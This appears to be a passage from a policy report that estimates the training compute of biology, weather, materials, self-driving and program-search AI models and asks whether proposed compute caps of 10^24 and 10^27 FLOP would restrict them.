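The projection for sequence models starts in February 2025 with Evo 2's training compute of 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Aguirre's cap is 448 times higher, and compute growing 3.7-fold a year would reach it in about 4.7 years. The table starts the specialised models at a tenth of Evo 2's compute on the same date. The dates in brackets use the ends of the intervals.

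| Family | Yearly growth | Reaches 10^24 | Reaches 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence models | 3.7 times (2.0–6.0) | Already over | Late 2029 (mid-2028 to late 2033) |
| Specialised models | 2.2 times (1.1–7.4) | Early 2027 (late 2025 to about 2040) | Late 2035 (2029 to after 2100) |

If the trend continues, MIRI's cap would soon affect structure predictors as well as DNA models, and even Aguirre's would start to matter for biology around the end of the decade. Recent models give reason to doubt that it will continue. On the trend, a leading model in January 2026 would have used about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. EDEN, which Basecamp presented as among the most compute-intensive biology models ever reported, used about a quarter of that, and less than Evo 2 had a year before. Biohub's May 2026 release doesn't indicate renewed growth either, because ESMC used about a tenth of Evo 2's compute and, as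 Biohub's Sal Candido told Benchling's *Behind the Model*, the team had built it about a year and a half earlier.

Another reason is money, since a run of 10^27 FLOP costs at least a billion dollars at the rental prices used earlier. Profluent, one of the better-known companies in the field, had raised $44 million in total by April 2025 (Kahn, 2025, *Biotech startup Profluent says it has discovered AI ‘scaling laws’*).

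Epoch AI also thinks that compute isn't the main limit on progress in biology. Its 2026 survey of 1,196 models focuses less on compute than Epoch's work usually does, because progress seems to depend more on the amount and quality of data. A successor to Evo 2 trained with 10^27 FLOP would need roughly 850 billion parameters and 200 trillion nucleotides if the model and its data grew by the same factor, about 21. Brixi and colleagues compiled 8.8 trillion nucleotides for Evo 2. Basecamp collects DNA from places such as soil, seawater and hot springs, and says it can add 2 billion genes a month. At that rate, it would need about eight years to gather enough, finishing well after the trend's date of late 2029.

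Profluent's chief executive, Ali Madani, told Kahn that protein modellers are nowhere near running out of data, since Profluent trained its largest model on 3.4 billion sequences and already had access to 80 billion. But a raw count overstates how much a model can learn. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) found that new entries in UniRef, a standard public collection of protein sequences, increasingly resemble old ones. Most of the diversity is in microbes that nobody has sequenced. If Epoch is right, money spent on collecting those sequences would help biology more than money spent on chips, and compute caps wouldn't restrict that collection.

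### What Evo 2 and EDEN gained above 10^24

Evo 2's 7-billion-parameter version took about 10^23 FLOP to train, a tenth of MIRI's cap, and the 40-billion-parameter version took 22 times as much, or about twice the cap. Brixi and colleagues report that the larger version predicts held-out DNA better and responds more strongly to deletions in two kinds of small regulatory RNA, where deletions should matter. They also report that its scores more closely track how fast messenger RNA decays in human cells. These gains are real but fairly modest, and they can't be attributed to size alone because the larger version was also trained on nearly four times as much data.

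The advantage is hard to find on other tasks. Evo 2 is only competitive with the best protein models of its type at predicting how mutations affect proteins. Munsamy and colleagues' chart comparing ten models on mutations in bacterial genes lists Evo 2 7B second, behind EDEN, and Evo 2 40B fifth. The order seems to reflect the scores, which would mean the smaller Evo 2 did better.

Researchers have used Evo 2 to design phages, viruses that infect only bacteria and might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year by the institute that led the work, reports that 16 of 285 designs reproduced and suppressed the bacteria they were meant to attack. Evo 2 did better at this than its predecessor, Evo 1. Arc Institute thinks the likely cause is an improved architecture, which would work just as well below a compute cap.

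The designers first fine-tuned Evo 2 on thousands of phage genomes. These genomes are only about 5,400 nucleotides long, so fine-tuning even the largest version would have taken roughly 10^19 FLOP, far below the level at which MIRI's draft agreement requires approval. Evo 2 is free to download, so such work could continue under the agreement. But the agreement would stop anyone from training a larger replacement, or one with more data, from scratch. A third group has distilled Evo 2 into a compact model for studying how DNA folds inside cells, which cut the time and memory needed by a factor of 500.

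EDEN provides more direct evidence about training beyond the cap, because its developers tested it as training went on. They periodically had the unfinished model generate large serine recombinases, enzymes that can insert long pieces of DNA at a chosen place in a genome and might be used to give a patient a working copy of a faulty gene. They checked the designs with a structure predictor, which gives a confidence score from 0 to 100 for how well a protein is likely to fold. The share of designs with high scores rose steadily until the end of training. Three example structures, from 1, 5 and 9 trillion tokens into training, scored 64.5, 74.1 and 84.4.

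A 10^24 cap would have stopped this run after 5 or 6 trillion tokens, depending on whether compute is taken from the reported total or the rule. Judging by the examples, the cap would have lowered predicted quality by about 10 points. That is an upper estimate in one respect, because Basecamp could have planned for the cap by training a model of about 17 billion parameters on the full dataset, which would have stayed just below 10^24 by the rule. The score is also only a computer's estimate of the quality of a computer-generated design.

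In laboratory tests, EDEN produced several working recombinases for each of the ten disease-related genes that Munsamy and colleagues tried, given only 30 nucleotides of the target site as a prompt. Of 33 antimicrobial peptides it designed, 32 were active against bacteria. None of these molecules is a medicine yet, and all need further work on safety and potency. These results show that a model trained with 1.95 × 10^24 FLOP can do useful design, but they don't show that a model trained with half the compute would have failed.

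Munsamy and colleagues claim a strong scaling relationship for recombinase design, based on versions with 1, 7 and 28 billion parameters. But the fine-tuning data grew along with the models, from 3,300 examples for the smallest to 340,000 and then 4 million for the largest. With more than a thousand times as many examples, the largest model would probably do better even if its size made no difference. Their pre-training comparison is cleaner because they trained models with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the same amount of data, 350 billion nucleotides each. The error of the full 28-billion-parameter model was close to what the trend from those smaller runs predicted, so the model's skill at predicting DNA was still improving smoothly when training crossed 10^24.

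### Bigger protein models and the effects of mutations

Better sequence prediction doesn't always make a model more useful, and the best evidence for this comes from proteins. Biologists often want to know which mutations a protein can tolerate, so that they can interpret a patient's genome or engineer a better enzyme. They can measure this by deep mutational scanning, in which they make thousands of variants of one protein and test how well each works. ProteinGym, the standard benchmark, collects more than 200 such experiments. A model's score is usually the Spearman correlation between its predictions and the measurements, which is 1 if the model ranks the variants perfectly and 0 if its ranking is no better than chance.

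Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, tested six sizes of ESM-2, an older ESM model, ranging from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, on 154 of these experiments. Performance peaked at 650 million parameters and was worse at 3 billion and 15 billion. For PTEN, a much-studied human protein, the best version had 150 million parameters. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with how well cells carrying each variant grew, while the correlations for the smallest and largest versions were below 0.3.

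Their explanation starts from how a sequence model scores a mutation:

score = log p(mutant) − log p(natural)

A score near zero means that the model gives the mutant about the same probability as the natural protein, and a very negative score means that the mutation is probably harmful. Larger models are better at predicting the natural amino acid, which is what they are trained to do. Suppose a model gives the natural amino acid at some position a probability of 0.3 and a harmless substitute 0.1. The substitute gets a mild score of −1.1. A larger model might give the natural amino acid a probability of 0.99. The other 19 amino acids then share the remaining 0.01, and on average each scores about −7.5, whether or not it is harmful. The larger model predicts the natural protein so well that it scores nearly every change as very harmful.

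Hou and colleagues find that performance is best when a model gives natural amino acids a moderate probability, around 0.3, and that all sizes of ESM-2 do about equally well in this range. More compute doesn't improve performance on this task and may reduce it. A model with 650 million parameters would have to train on about 250 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP, so MIRI's cap is far above the training compute of the model size that works best here.

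Other studies also found little or no benefit from larger models. *Efficient inference, training, and fine-tuning of protein language models* reports that ESM models performed best at 650 million parameters on 94 human proteins. *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2* tested models on properties that matter in developing antibody drugs. Larger models were no better at predicting whether antibodies clump together, how tightly they bind or how long they last in the body, and only marginally better at predicting heat stability and unwanted immune reactions.

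One objection is that these results may be due to a shortage of data rather than to model size. *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* points out that ESM-2's developers didn't increase the training data along with the model's size, so the largest versions may have had too little data to benefit from their size. *ProteomeLM* describes a different kind of protein model, whose performance improved up to 112 million parameters, then stalled or fell at 328 million. Variants of the large version with other layouts behaved the same way early in training, so its developers concluded that they had run out of data.

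Spinner and colleagues tested the effect of training data alone. They ran ProteinGym on 14 models that were identical except that each was trained on a different year's version of UniRef, from 2011 to 2024. Accuracy fluctuated, and it fell between 2018 and 2021 although UniRef gained a billion sequences. They think the results depend heavily on which sequences are added, and they don't conclude that the field has hit a ceiling. For one well-studied bacterial enzyme, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to over 0.6 across the years.

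Laboratory data helped much more. The best of the 14 models averaged a correlation of 0.38 without any measurements. When Spinner and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model on top, using measurements for 10% of the variants, the correlation rose to 0.52, and with 80% it reached about 0.675. These figures are somewhat inflated because the same position in a protein could appear in both the training and the test data. For the bacterial enzyme, a single earlier experiment improved predictions about as much as a decade's growth in sequence data.

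A single ProteinGym average could also hide tasks on which larger models do improve. Alex Carlin argues in a blog post that the benchmark mixes binding, catalysis, growth and other measurements that have little in common, and that in some of them the model isn't given the molecule the protein is supposed to act on.

### Where scale still helps

The hope that protein models would gain even more from size than text models do goes back at least to *RITA* (2022), which reported a steeper scaling curve for proteins than for language. It tested models only up to 1.2 billion parameters and measured their error in predicting sequences. Serrano and colleagues later found diminishing returns on much the same measure. They claim that a model with 35 million parameters, trained on a reduced dataset, came close to ESM-2's 15-billion-parameter version and to xTrimoPGLM.

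Predicting protein structure is a better case for scale than predicting the effects of mutations. Even Hou and colleagues accept that larger sequence models are better at predicting structure. Biohub's code release, *A world model of protein biology*, claims that larger ESMC models are better at predicting which distant parts of a protein touch. But when ESMC first appeared, EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian* claimed that it matched or beat far larger models of the previous generation. Both claims come from the developers, and they are compatible if better data and methods improve performance at every model size while larger models still outperform smaller ones built the same way.

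Profluent makes the strongest claim that larger models are better at designing proteins. According to Kahn, the company found that larger versions of ProGen3 generate a wider variety of proteins that still work in the laboratory, and that they learn faster when researchers feed the test results back in. Profluent was also explaining to investors why it should build bigger models. If the results hold up, they matter more than a benchmark average, because designing a protein and testing it is much closer to how a drug company would use such a model.

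The best recent design results nonetheless come from a system whose base model is well under MIRI's cap. Biohub used ESMFold2 to design small proteins to bind five targets in cancer and immunology, including PD-L1, which tumours use to hide from the immune system. In the laboratory, 36% to 88% of the compact designs bound their target, depending on the target, as did 15% to 29% of the antibody-based designs. The search took days, while Biohub puts the usual time to develop one such candidate for preclinical testing at three to four years.

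## Weather, materials and self-driving models

Evo 2 and EDEN are over MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP partly because biologists have trillions of nucleotides to train on. Weather forecasters have only a few decades of good records, and their best-known models used between about a thousandth and a fortieth of the compute the cap allows. Materials models are also well below the cap. The likely exceptions are a few very large weather models and the video models that companies use to train robots and self-driving cars.

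### How a model learns the weather

A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of physics for it in short time steps. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading system of this kind. According to *Aurora* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024), ECMWF's ten-day forecast takes about 65 minutes on 352 supercomputer nodes. An AI model learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere turns into the next, instead of solving the equations.

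Most developers use ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a blend of observations and the output of physical models, which gives it values even for places where nobody took a measurement. ERA5 has hourly snapshots on a grid with points about 28 kilometres apart at the equator. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) uses 71 quantities from ERA5, such as wind, temperature and humidity at different heights. With 721 × 1,440 grid points, that comes to 74 million numbers per snapshot.

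During training, the model receives a snapshot and predicts the one six hours later. Software compares the prediction with ERA5 and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error:

state in six hours ≈ F(state now)

To make a ten-day forecast, the neural network F runs 40 times, using each prediction as the input for the next, so small errors accumulate. Developers usually add a short final training stage in which the model forecasts several steps in a row and learns from the combined error. The finished model takes very little compute to run. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, report that their model produces a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on a single chip.

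### The compute behind the best-known forecasters

Subramanian and colleagues estimated the training compute of GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model from 2023, by running its public code. One six-hour prediction takes 2.97 × 10^13 FLOP. The main stage of training had 300,000 rounds of 32 predictions each, and the factor of 3 includes the work of learning from them:

(2.97 × 10^13) × 32 × 300,000 × 3 = 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP

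The multi-step stage added about 2.2 × 10^20, for a total of 1.1 × 10^21. MIRI's cap is about 900 times higher.

For other models, the chips and the training time give an estimate. Microsoft's Aurora has 1.3 billion parameters, and its main training stage took 32 of Nvidia's A100 chips about two and a half weeks. In Subramanian and colleagues' largest run, each A100 sustained about 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which was 40% of its top speed. At that rate, Aurora took:

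32 chips × 420 hours × 3,600 × (1.25 × 10^14) = 6 × 10^21 FLOP

This figure leaves out later fine-tuning. But Aurora would still be below a fifth of MIRI's cap even if the figure were off by as much as Epoch AI allows for its speculative estimates.

Huawei's Pangu-Weather consists of four models, for forecasts of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Each took 16 days to train on 192 V100s, an older Nvidia chip with a top speed of about 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If the chips had run at top speed throughout, the four runs together would have used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The models have 256 million parameters in total, and each made 100 passes over 39 years of hourly snapshots, dividing each snapshot into about 521,000 blocks. If each block counts as a token, the 6 × N × D rule gives a lower maximum of 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP for all four. The actual total would be lower still, because most of the layers work on a coarser version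 with a quarter as many blocks.

ECMWF now runs its own AI models alongside its physical one. Version 2 of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) went live on 12 May 2026, and ECMWF (2026) reports that the single-forecast model predicts waves several days ahead substantially better than the physical system does. Another AIFS model, described in ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* (2026), produces 51 slightly different forecasts four times a day to show users how uncertain the outlook is. It trained for about a week on 32 GH200s, which contain the same kind of processor as the H100. At the H100's top speed of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, that is at most 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP.

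The true figure is probably much lower. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports training several forecasters on H100s, where an earlier AIFS model sustained only 3.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. At that speed, training the current ensemble model would have taken about 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP. GraphCast was even slower, partly because it spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory. Training a weather model can therefore occupy many chips for weeks while doing little of the arithmetic that a cap counts. Most of these models would probably fall below 10^22 FLOP and need no approval under MIRI's draft.

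ECMWF's training runs aren't obviously getting bigger either. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) trained a high-resolution ensemble model for about seven days on 128 H100s, four times as many chips as ECMWF used to train the version it runs today.

### What more compute adds to a forecast

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether weather models improve with compute as predictably as language models do. They used a simple, common network design so that clever engineering wouldn't obscure the effect of size. They built 15 versions with 0.7 million to 457 million parameters and set training budgets from 6 × 10^16 to 6 × 10^19 FLOP. Within each budget, a larger model can train on fewer weather snapshots, and an intermediate size has the lowest error.

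To save compute, they trained each model in one continuous run instead of starting again for each budget. They kept the learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each step, constant during this run. Whenever a model reached a budget, they branched off a copy and lowered the copy's learning rate to zero over the last 5% of its run.

Error fell steadily over the whole range. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.584 and the best number of snapshots as C^0.431, where C is the compute budget. At 6 × 10^19 FLOP, a model with 204 million parameters beat ECMWF's physical forecast and roughly matched GraphCast. Including the multi-step stage, its training took 8.4 × 10^19 FLOP, a thirteenth of GraphCast's total and less than one ten-thousandth of MIRI's cap.

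They then used the trend to plan two larger runs and predict the results. One model had 385 million parameters and was trained with 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and the other had 1.24 billion and was trained with 2.25 × 10^21. Both stopped improving before they reached the predicted error, probably because they had run out of new ERA5 data. The smaller model had gone through the training years about 6 times and the larger one about 14 times, and the gap between their errors on training data and on new data suggested that they were memorising. Stronger measures against memorising narrowed the gap for the larger model but didn't bring its error down to the predicted level. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the amount and resolution of the data may limit models of this size.

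The larger run used 1/444 of MIRI's cap. If the fitted trend is extended to 10^24 FLOP, the best model would have about 43 billion parameters and would be trained on the same 38 years of weather data about 190 times. A developer with only ERA5 would have little reason to train it.

Yu and colleagues seem more optimistic about scale. They trained versions of GraphCast, Aurora, Pangu-Weather, AIFS and a fifth model, SFNO, on ERA5 and fitted:

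error ∝ D^(−β)

D is the amount of data a model has processed. For Aurora, β is 0.51, so ten times as much data cuts the error by a factor of up to 3.2. For GraphCast it is 0.36, which makes a factor of 2.3. Given a fixed budget, they would spend more of it on data than on parameters. (They also found that wide, shallow networks worked best, and that two of the five did well with a single layer, so six hours of weather may be a fairly simple thing to predict.)

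The two studies don't really conflict. Subramanian and colleagues point out that Yu's runs used up to about 10^18 FLOP and ended before completing one pass through the data, so no snapshot was repeated. Additional new data improves models a great deal, but little of it is available.

Pangu-Weather is a partial counterexample to the saturation result. Bi and colleagues' models were still improving after 100 passes through the data, and they stopped only because they had used up their compute budget. But each model had only about 64 million parameters, and a small model has less capacity to memorise its training data. This suggests that forecasters could use somewhat more compute than the saturation result implies, but still far less than 10^24 FLOP for models of that size.

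Average error can also mislead. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang, 2026) examines the same family of models on forecasts up to ten days ahead. Error averaged over all 71 quantities can follow a scaling law even when the law breaks down for many individual quantities late in the forecast. A larger model may therefore improve next week's humidity forecast less than the average trend suggests.

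### Weather models that might be over the cap

Subramanian and colleagues note that the largest weather models now have around 100 billion parameters. They cite work from two American national laboratories, ORBIT from Oak Ridge and AERIS from Argonne. Whether a model of that size exceeds MIRI's cap also depends on how many tokens it processes, and that number depends on how finely the model divides the map.

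With square patches four grid points wide, as in Subramanian's models, one ERA5 snapshot makes 64,800 tokens and the 38 training years make about 2.2 × 10^10. By the 6 × N × D rule, each pass by a 100-billion-parameter model would take 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so the model would need 77 passes to reach MIRI's cap of 10^24. If every grid point were its own token, each pass would use 16 times as many tokens, and five passes would reach the cap. Both laboratories have supercomputers that could do this in days or weeks. Models of this size could therefore be on either side of 10^24 FLOP, depending on the length of the run, but would be far below 10^27.

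ERA5's limits needn't apply to future models. Bodnar and colleagues trained Aurora on six datasets with more than a million hours of weather, much of it simulated, and found that the variety improved its forecasts. Finer grids would also provide more training data. With grid points one kilometre apart, a snapshot would have almost 800 times as many points as one in ERA5, and Subramanian's 1.24-billion-parameter model would reach 10^24 FLOP in about eight passes over a record of the same length. No such record exists, and even ECMWF's analyses at 0.1 degrees, about 11 kilometres, go back only to 2016. A cap of 10^24 FLOP could eventually hinder detailed forecasts of thunderstorms and floods, but someone would have to produce the data first.

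### Atoms and crystals

Atoms settle into arrangements with low energy, so chemists can predict whether a new material will be stable by calculating energies. The standard method, density functional theory (DFT), derives the energy from quantum mechanics. It is accurate enough to be useful but slow, and doubling the number of atoms multiplies the computation several times.

A machine-learned potential is a neural network that imitates DFT. It takes the positions and types of the atoms and predicts the total energy, from which it can also derive the force on each atom:

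force = −(change in energy ÷ change in the atom's position)

A program can then move every atom slightly in the direction of its force, use the network to predict new forces, and repeat. Researchers use this to simulate how ions move through a battery material, or to find where a molecule sticks to a catalyst.

One of the largest such models is UMA, which Meta released in 2025. Meta trained it on about half a billion atomic structures. The medium-sized version has 1.4 billion parameters, but only about 50 million of them take part in the calculation for any given structure, and only those count as N. With each atom as a token and a generous 100 atoms per structure, one pass over the data takes:

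6 × (5 × 10^7) × (5 × 10^10) = 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP

That figure is too low, because this kind of network reuses its parameters for every pair of neighbouring atoms, and deriving the forces takes extra computation. Multiplying by 300 to allow for both gives 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP per pass. Even ten passes would use less than a twentieth of MIRI's cap.

Other models are used to find new crystals. GNoME, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, predicts the energy of candidate crystals proposed by other software. DFT calculations then check the promising ones, and the results become new training data. DeepMind reported 2.2 million new crystals, of which it considered about 380,000 the most stable. It doesn't seem to have published a figure for training compute. A generous estimate would assume that GNoME had 100 million parameters and made 1,000 passes over ten million crystals of 50 atoms each. With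 the same factor of 300, that makes 9 × 10^22 FLOP, about an eleventh of MIRI's cap.

Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals directly by refining a random arrangement of atoms step by step, and users can request properties such as magnetism. It has fewer than 50 million parameters and was trained on only about 600,000 crystals, each with at most 20 atoms in its repeating unit. By the same calculation, training would take almost a million passes over the data to reach 10^24 FLOP.

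Producing the training data can take far more computation than training the model. The DFT calculations for OMol25, one of UMA's datasets, took about six billion processor-core hours. If each core did 10^10 operations a second, which is a guess, that would be about 2 × 10^23 operations. Of the two proposals, only Aguirre's would count this computation, and his cap is thousands of times higher than this estimate.

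Unlike weather forecasters, materials researchers can generate more data if they can pay for the calculations, so their models may keep growing for longer. UMA's developers fitted scaling laws to decide how large to make it. A successor would have to use at least twenty times UMA's compute, and probably much more, before MIRI's cap affected it.

### Self-driving cars and robots

Neither Waymo nor Tesla has published how much compute it used to train its self-driving software, so outsiders can't tell whether the training exceeded MIRI's cap. They can't work it out from the computer in the car either, because the need to react within a fraction of a second limits the model's size but not the amount of driving it learned from.

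In 2025, Waymo published a scaling study based on 500,000 hours of driving. If each second of driving produced 1,000 tokens, a model with 5 billion parameters would use roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP per pass over the data, a twentieth of MIRI's cap. The token rate and parameter count are assumptions, and either could be off by a factor of ten. Waymo found that its models improved predictably with compute, much as language models do, which gives it a reason to train larger ones. Some driving models also start from a general language model. Waymo built its experimental model EMMA on Google's Gemini, so a lineage or causal-graph rule would add Gemini's training compute to EMMA's.

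Better figures are available for world models, which generate video of what might happen next. Developers use them to produce rare or dangerous scenes that would be hard to film, such as a child running into the road. The British company Wayve trained GAIA-1, an early example from 2023, in two parts. Each took 15 days, one on 64 A100s and the other on 32. At 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, the two parts total 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

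Nvidia's Cosmos, a family of world models for robots and self-driving cars, is much larger. Nvidia says it trained the first versions, released in January 2025, on a cluster of 10,000 H100s over three months. At 30–50% utilisation, such a cluster performs between 2.3 × 10^25 and 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That total covers the whole family, and Nvidia may not have kept every chip busy. But if it did, it would have had to divide the work evenly among more than 20 runs to keep each one below MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, so the largest model is probably over that cap. Even at the chips' top speed, the total would be less than a twelfth of Aguirre's cap.

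Cosmos seems to fit Aguirre's definition of tool AI, since it makes video and does nothing by itself, but it would exceed the lower cap. As with Evo 2, developers could keep using and fine-tuning the existing models, which Nvidia lets anyone download. But nobody could train a successor of the same size unless MIRI's exemption for self-driving cars also covered the models used to train those cars.

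Robots that follow spoken or written instructions often depend on a language model too. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024 that controls robot arms, took about 21,500 A100-hours to train, or roughly 10^22 FLOP. It builds on the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters and took another 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 2 trillion tokens. The total, mostly from language training, is about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's cap.

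### Distance from each cap

Only the figure for Subramanian's largest run comes directly from the developers. The rest are estimates, and "at most" marks those that probably overstate the compute.

| Model or class | Training compute (FLOP) | Against MIRI's 10^24 | Against Aguirre's 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 1.1 × 10^21 | 900 times below | 900,000 times below |
| Subramanian's largest run | 2.25 × 10^21 | 440 times below | 440,000 times below |
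| Aurora, without fine-tuning | 6 × 10^21 | 170 times below | 170,000 times below |
| AIFS ENS v2 | At most 1.9 × 10^22 | At least 50 times below | At least 50,000 times below |
| Pangu-Weather, all four models | At most 2.7 × 10^22 | At least 37 times below | At least 37,000 times below |
| Weather models with about 100 billion parameters | Unknown | **Possibly above** | Far below |
| MatterGen, assuming 1,000 passes | At most 10^21 | At least 1,000 times below | At least a million times below |
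| UMA, assuming ten passes | At most 4.5 × 10^22 | At least 22 times below | At least 22,000 times below |
| GNoME | Unpublished; at most 9 × 10^22 on generous assumptions | At least 11 times below | At least 11,000 times below |
| Software in Waymo's and Tesla's cars | Unpublished | Unknown | Unknown |
| GAIA-1 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 60 times below | 60,000 times below |
| OpenVLA, with its language model | About 10^23 | 10 times below | 10,000 times below |
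| Cosmos, all first versions together | 2.3–3.9 × 10^25 | **23–39 times above** | 26–43 times below |

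## Research systems built on general language models

Research systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve depend on a general language model, while developers can train weather and protein models without one. AlphaEvolve is ordinary software that sends requests to Gemini, Google's general language model, and uses the replies, so building it took no new training run. A compute cap wouldn't restrict that software, but it could stop Google from training the next Gemini.

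Google doesn't publish Gemini's training compute, but figures from Epoch AI allow a rough estimate for models of its class. Epoch puts the largest biology training runs at around 10^24 FLOP, about two orders of magnitude below frontier runs. A frontier language model would therefore take about 10^26 FLOP, which is a hundred times MIRI's cap and a tenth of Aguirre's. Individual models could differ widely from this estimate, particularly the smaller versions that companies sell as cheap and fast. Whether a cap would rule out such a research system depends on whether the system would still work with a smaller language model or one that already exists.

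### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that improves computer programs. The user supplies a working program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes an evaluator, a piece of code that runs any candidate program and gives it a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. The software picks earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt, usually with their scores.
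2. Gemini reads the prompt and proposes edits to the code.
3. The software applies the edits and runs the evaluator, often with easy tests first so that it can drop weak candidates early.
4. Promising programs go into the database, where later prompts can draw on them.

Two versions of Gemini generate candidates. Gemini 2.0 Flash is faster and produces many, while Gemini 2.0 Pro is more capable and occasionally produces better ones. A bad candidate from either model does little harm because the evaluator gives it a low score.

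One task was to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of numbers (matrices) with as few multiplications as possible. A method from 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve started from a standard optimisation program, changed it heavily, and found a method for complex numbers that takes 48. Anyone can check this by working through the algebra. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

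Google also reports internal gains from AlphaEvolve that outsiders can't check. A new scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of the computing capacity in its data centres, and faster code for one common operation cut Gemini's training time by 1%. MIRI's draft would ban research into better AI algorithms, so it might prohibit using AlphaEvolve to speed up training even if AlphaEvolve ran on a small model.

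### The same loop with a smaller language model

Novikov and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see how much it matters. They replaced the mixture of models with a single small one and repeated the matrix task three times. The results got worse, and they conclude that every component they tested, including the stronger language model, improves results significantly. The experiment is good evidence that a better model helps, but because they don't name the small model, it doesn't show what a model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP could do.

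*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on 67 problems, compared a strong language model with a cheaper one that cost about a fifteenth as much per token read and a thirtieth as much per token written. On a fairly simple problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls. If the calls were of similar length, it reached the same result for between a seventh and a fifteenth of the price, and beating the published record cost a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, about Nikodym sets, the cheaper model missed the most elaborate constructions.

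Georgiev and colleagues also found that runs using only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheap ones, perhaps because weaker models add variety. They suspect that strong models matter more when a problem needs deeper insight. But price is only a loose guide to training compute, and the cheap models may themselves exceed MIRI's cap.

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, gives firmer evidence because one of the language models it used is small and public. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). It runs the same kind of loop but changes only one short function, of at most 10 to 20 lines. The default model was Codey, a Google coding model, but they repeated one experiment with StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters. StarCoder's developers trained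 it on about a trillion tokens, so the rule gives:

6 × (15 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^22 FLOP

Energy use supports this. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that one FunSearch experiment takes 250–500 kilowatt-hours, about 0.5% of the energy used to train StarCoder. Training therefore took 50,000–100,000 kilowatt-hours. If each A100 chip draws 0.4 kilowatts and sustains 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, as in the largest weather run of Subramanian and colleagues, training used between 6 × 10^22 and 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which puts StarCoder at about a tenth of MIRI's cap.

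The experiment was about cap sets, which are collections of points on a many-dimensional grid, three positions wide in each direction, with no three points on a line. Mathematicians want to know how fast the largest cap set grows as the number of dimensions rises. They can prove a minimum rate by finding a large example of a related object, an admissible set. With Codey, FunSearch found an admissible set of the greatest possible size in two of five runs. With StarCoder, it found none of that size in five runs, but its best sets still improved on the record from before FunSearch.

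The gap between the two models may be due to chance. If they were equally good and two of the ten runs succeeded, both successes would be Codey's 22% of the time. But using a language model clearly mattered. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced it with random changes to the code, the search stalled far from the goal, even after 50 million programs.

A model trained with a tenth of the compute MIRI's cap allows was therefore enough for a real, if narrow, mathematical advance, and a FunSearch run with StarCoder costs only about $800–1,400. But a small model can be used on a narrower range of problems. Novikov and colleagues report that FunSearch needed millions of samples from its language model and did not benefit from a larger one, while their own system, AlphaEvolve, needs thousands, edits hundreds of lines of code and does benefit. The number of samples matters because each one has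 to be tested. Finding the full-sized admissible set took about two million programs, and testing them would take about 228 years on one computer if each test took an hour instead of seconds.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, counts four mathematical problems on which DeepMind used FunSearch successfully. For AlphaEvolve he counts thirteen, plus matrix multiplication and several practical problems at Google. He also noted that nobody outside Google could use AlphaEvolve at the time. Google Cloud now offers it as a service, which still uses Gemini Flash and Pro to generate proposals.

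Other developers have built open versions of the loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025) claims to match or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, and to get good results for the money from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Some open-weight models are still large enough to exceed a cap, as DeepSeek-V3 does MIRI's.

A new coding model trained at MIRI's cap would use eleven times StarCoder's training compute and could draw on several more years of published methods. A version of AlphaEvolve built on that model would probably perform better than FunSearch but worse than the original AlphaEvolve, though no one seems to have tried it.

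### When a language model also does the checking

AlphaEvolve works only if code can score the answer. Code can't score most scientific ideas, so other systems use a language model to judge them.

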